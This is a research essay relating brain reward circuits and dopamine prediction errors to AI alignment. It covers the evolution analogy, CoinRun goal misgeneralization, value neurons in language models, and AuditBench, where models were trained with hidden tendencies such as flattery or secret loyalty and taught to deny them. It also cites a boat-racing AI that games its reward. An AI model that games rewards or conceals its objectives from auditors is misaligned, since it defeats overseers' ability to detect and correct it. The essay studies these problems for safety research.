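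Byrnes argues that the brain's Steering Subsystem needs its own visual system, cruder than the visual cortex. Mice, for example, have an innate circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird of prey. The visual cortex could learn to recognise such shapes, but which of its neurons did so would depend on the mouse's experience, so genes could not connect those neurons to the escape circuit in advance. For the same reason, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.

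On this view, a goal like getting out of debt develops as innate rewards shape what a person learns about the world, and is not itself an innate drive.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, connect this division to new maps of the cells in the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. Chen and Macosko suggest that a learning system can grow by repeating a few kinds of circuit, whereas innate drives and reflexes each need specialised cells. They call the Steering Subsystem the organism's reward function.

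The maps are good evidence that these deep regions contain many specialised circuits, but weaker evidence that the circuits calculate reward. Swallowing also needs specialised circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and it could work without reward. The boundary between the systems is also less sharp than their names imply. Chen and Macosko put the pallidum in the Steering Subsystem, yet neurons in the ventral pallidum responded to tones that rats had learned to associate with sugar or salt. In zebra finches, a learned memory of the tutor's song seems to help determine the reward, so innate circuits cannot be the whole reward function.

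Chen and Macosko compare people who eat refined sugar with an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more points by circling endlessly to collect power-ups. The AI got plenty of reward, but its designers had chosen a reward that did not match what they wanted. Someone who lives on sweets may also get plenty of reward, so the parallel works if evolution corresponds to the designers. But neither case shows a trained system pursuing something other than its training reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the two problems, calling a mismatch between the designers' intention and the base objective an outer alignment problem, and a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective an inner alignment problem.

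Byrnes concludes from the division that an AI with a brain-like learning system would by default have motives quite unlike ours, because its developers could give it any reward function. It would have human social instincts only if researchers worked out how these instincts function and persuaded developers to include them. Some intelligent, capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts, which Byrnes takes to suggest that an AI could be intelligent without them.

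### Is evolution a guide to AI training?

Some critics think the evolution comparison should have little influence on what we expect from AI. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that human evolution gives very little usable evidence about how a trained system's values relate to its training objective, and that human learning is much more informative. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes a related argument about abilities. Together, the animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps, while natural selection acts on genes over generations. A training algorithm that adjusts an AI's connections directly after each batch of data is more like the animals' learning than natural selection.

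Defenders of the evolution comparison say it had a more limited purpose. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant says it was originally meant to show that selecting strongly for something need not produce agents that want it. The participant also doubts that the brain is a better model than evolution in every respect. Brains seem to use something like TD learning, but they may not use gradients, the calculations that tell a training algorithm how to adjust each connection. The participant thinks evolution does roughly follow a gradient.

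This limited use of evolution seems right, and Turner relies on it too. One clear example is enough to refute the claim that selection for X always produces agents that pursue X. But the example is weak evidence of how often an AI will pursue something else, or how different that goal will be, because our ancestors' brains never received a running score of their fitness from their genes.

Human learning is a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is, because reward arrives during learning and changes the system that receives it. But a commenter on Pope's 2022 post asked what the training objective of human learning is. Without knowing that objective, we can't measure how far people's goals have moved away from it.

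A musician who practises for applause may be pursuing something that her reward system scores directly, or something that once predicted reward and became attractive only because it used to come with her parents' affection. Behaviour and dopamine might look the same in both cases, since moving reward from one event to another can leave every prediction error unchanged. So the learning comparison supports the idea that a teaching signal and a goal can differ, but it does not yet show how much they usually do.

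### Copying the brain's reward functions

Mineault and colleagues hope that neuroscientists can find the brain's reward functions and that engineers can then use selected parts of them in AI, leaving out those that lead to aggression or power-seeking. They hope to avoid outcomes like the one in a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI rewarded for every paperclip it makes might turn the whole world into paperclips. Human needs, by contrast, usually weaken as we satisfy them, and people have social motives and some caution about drastic change.

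If we apply the set-point equation to the paperclips with a set point of 100, the hundredth paperclip reduces the distance from 1 to 0 and earns a reward of 1. The next one increases the distance to 1 and earns −1, so the AI would have no incentive to keep making more. But it might still take extreme measures to make sure it always had exactly 100, so a set point alone would not make it safe.

They describe three ways to find the brain's reward functions: tracing the circuits and genes involved, working backwards from prediction errors, and combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings. To find the objectives that shape the brain's representations more generally, they also consider training artificial networks on different objectives and seeing which network's activity best matches the brain's.

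How well a network matches the brain is a poor guide to the brain's objective. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, in which a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well. For vision, they report that standard scores for similarity to the brain had barely changed in six years.

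Among the obstacles they list are:

- More than one objective can fit the same data.
- People have many kinds of reward, which depend on the state of the body and change over a lifetime.
- Inverse reinforcement learning works mainly in simple settings, and makes assumptions that probably don't hold for people.
- There is little data on rewards that the brain generates itself, apart from a few cases such as songbirds and fruit flies.
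- Researchers have few tools for tracing how genes produce the wiring behind innate rewards.

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and found the human reward function, an AI trained with it might learn different goals from ours, because its body, experiences and learning algorithm would be different. Identical twins presumably start with very similar reward functions, yet they can grow up to want different things. The proposal would therefore need tests of what the AI pursues, as well as a good copy of the human reward function.

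### Networks whose training reward we know

Researchers know an artificial network's training reward because they chose it, so they can check whether the network's internal activity reveals that reward, a prediction of value or a goal the network pursues.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and much-cited test. The team trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

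The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The team examined the critic's output for 950 images from the game. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no clear difference. To see whether the actor had learned the same thing, the team made it possible for the agent to pass through the end wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

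| Part of the system | What it favoured |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Reaching the coin |
| Critic | Being next to the end wall |
| Actor | Moving right |

Recording the critic therefore revealed a value estimate but not the training reward or the agent's apparent goal. The team discovered that goal only by watching the agent move. A TD error calculated from the critic would not have revealed the reward or the goal either. Suppose the value is 9 beside the wall and 5 beyond it, with no reward and γ at 1. As the agent passes through, the error is 0 + 5 − 9 = −4. From this negative error, we might conclude that the agent had made a mistake, although it was doing what it had learned to do.

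In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests were twice as common as keys during training. When the team reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including keys it could not use. Its behavior resembles that of Parkinson and colleagues' rats, which kept pressing a lever for a cue after they had lost interest in the sugar it had predicted. Langosco and colleagues do not interpret their results as evidence of mesa-optimization, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search.

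Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also studied CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, and their results suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no recording from inside the agent could show that it had been trained to get coins. The program that rewarded the agent was outside its network, and training did not have to leave a copy of it inside. An animal's reward circuits, however, are in the same brain as the circuits they train, and they keep working throughout its life. Failure to find the training reward inside an AI therefore does not imply that neuroscientists will fail to find a reward signal in a brain.

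#### Prediction errors in language models

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a simple game in which it chose left or right twice and then read how many points it had won. Over repeated rounds, it often learned the best choices without any change to its connections.

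The team fitted a TD learner to the model's choices and calculated its TD errors. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features, to look for features inside the model that matched these errors. The best match had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Switching off this one feature made the model play worse and less like a TD learner.

This was a functioning prediction error, but the points existed only in the text of the game and were not the model's training reward. Someone who found this feature without knowing the model's history might wrongly conclude that its developers had trained it to win points. The team also found TD-like signals when the model read sequences of names with no rewards and learned which names tended to follow which. Similarly, dopamine in Costa and colleagues' rats responded to unpredicted neutral sounds.

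In a second task, calibration did not depend on the model's own choices. The model read the moves of separate learning programs in a small grid, and the team, who knew those programs' TD errors, could compare them directly with the model's internal features. But this worked because the team already knew the programs' rewards, whereas researchers studying animals are trying to discover what the animals' rewards are.

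In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's internal activity before it began to answer. The probe needed less than 1% of the available units, and the researchers call these "value neurons". Across four models and two sets of questions, its average score was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

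They found "dopamine neurons" in a similar way. After each paragraph of an answer, they had the model complete the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, the TD error is 0.5 with γ at 1. They trained a second probe to predict large changes in the chance of success.

The value neurons seem to matter for reasoning. Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of them in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested. Switching off the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6%. Factual recall, which they also tested in one layer, hardly changed when the value neurons were off. They caution that the selected units may overlap with units that are unusually active in general, so the damage might not be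 specific to value.

These neurons contain information about the chance of success, which is a value estimate. For models trained to give correct answers, that estimate is closely related to the training reward. But the researchers chose to predict correctness, and they needed graded answers to train both probes. Smith and colleagues' method for predicting people's snack choices relied on behaviour similarly. The results also do not show that the model pursues correct answers as a goal, or that the "dopamine neurons" contribute to its learning. Training was already over in these experiments, so the signals could only affect what the model did next.

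#### Searching for a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to these tendencies.

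An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what that model was hiding. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful additional tool had another AI write many openings, which the model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

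Tools that examined or changed the models' internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. Those models had learned their tendencies from documents describing them and had the weaker training against admitting them. The tools gave little or no benefit on several other kinds of model. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced success across all 56 models to 22.3%.

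In this test, what the models wrote was a better guide to their tendencies than their internal activity. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence that the investigator then failed to use or interpret correctly, so a more capable investigator might learn more from the internal activity. The hidden tendencies also may not have been mesa-objectives, since a model can flatter people out of something like habit, without searching for ways to please them.

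Researchers could use similar tests to check the methods of neuroscience. One team could train artificial agents with various reward functions. Each agent's network would contain the circuit that calculates its reward, as an animal's brain does. A second team could then record the network's activity and try to identify the training reward, the value estimates and the goals without seeing how the agents behave. The first team would know which answers about reward were right, and could test the answers about goals by putting the agents in new situations.
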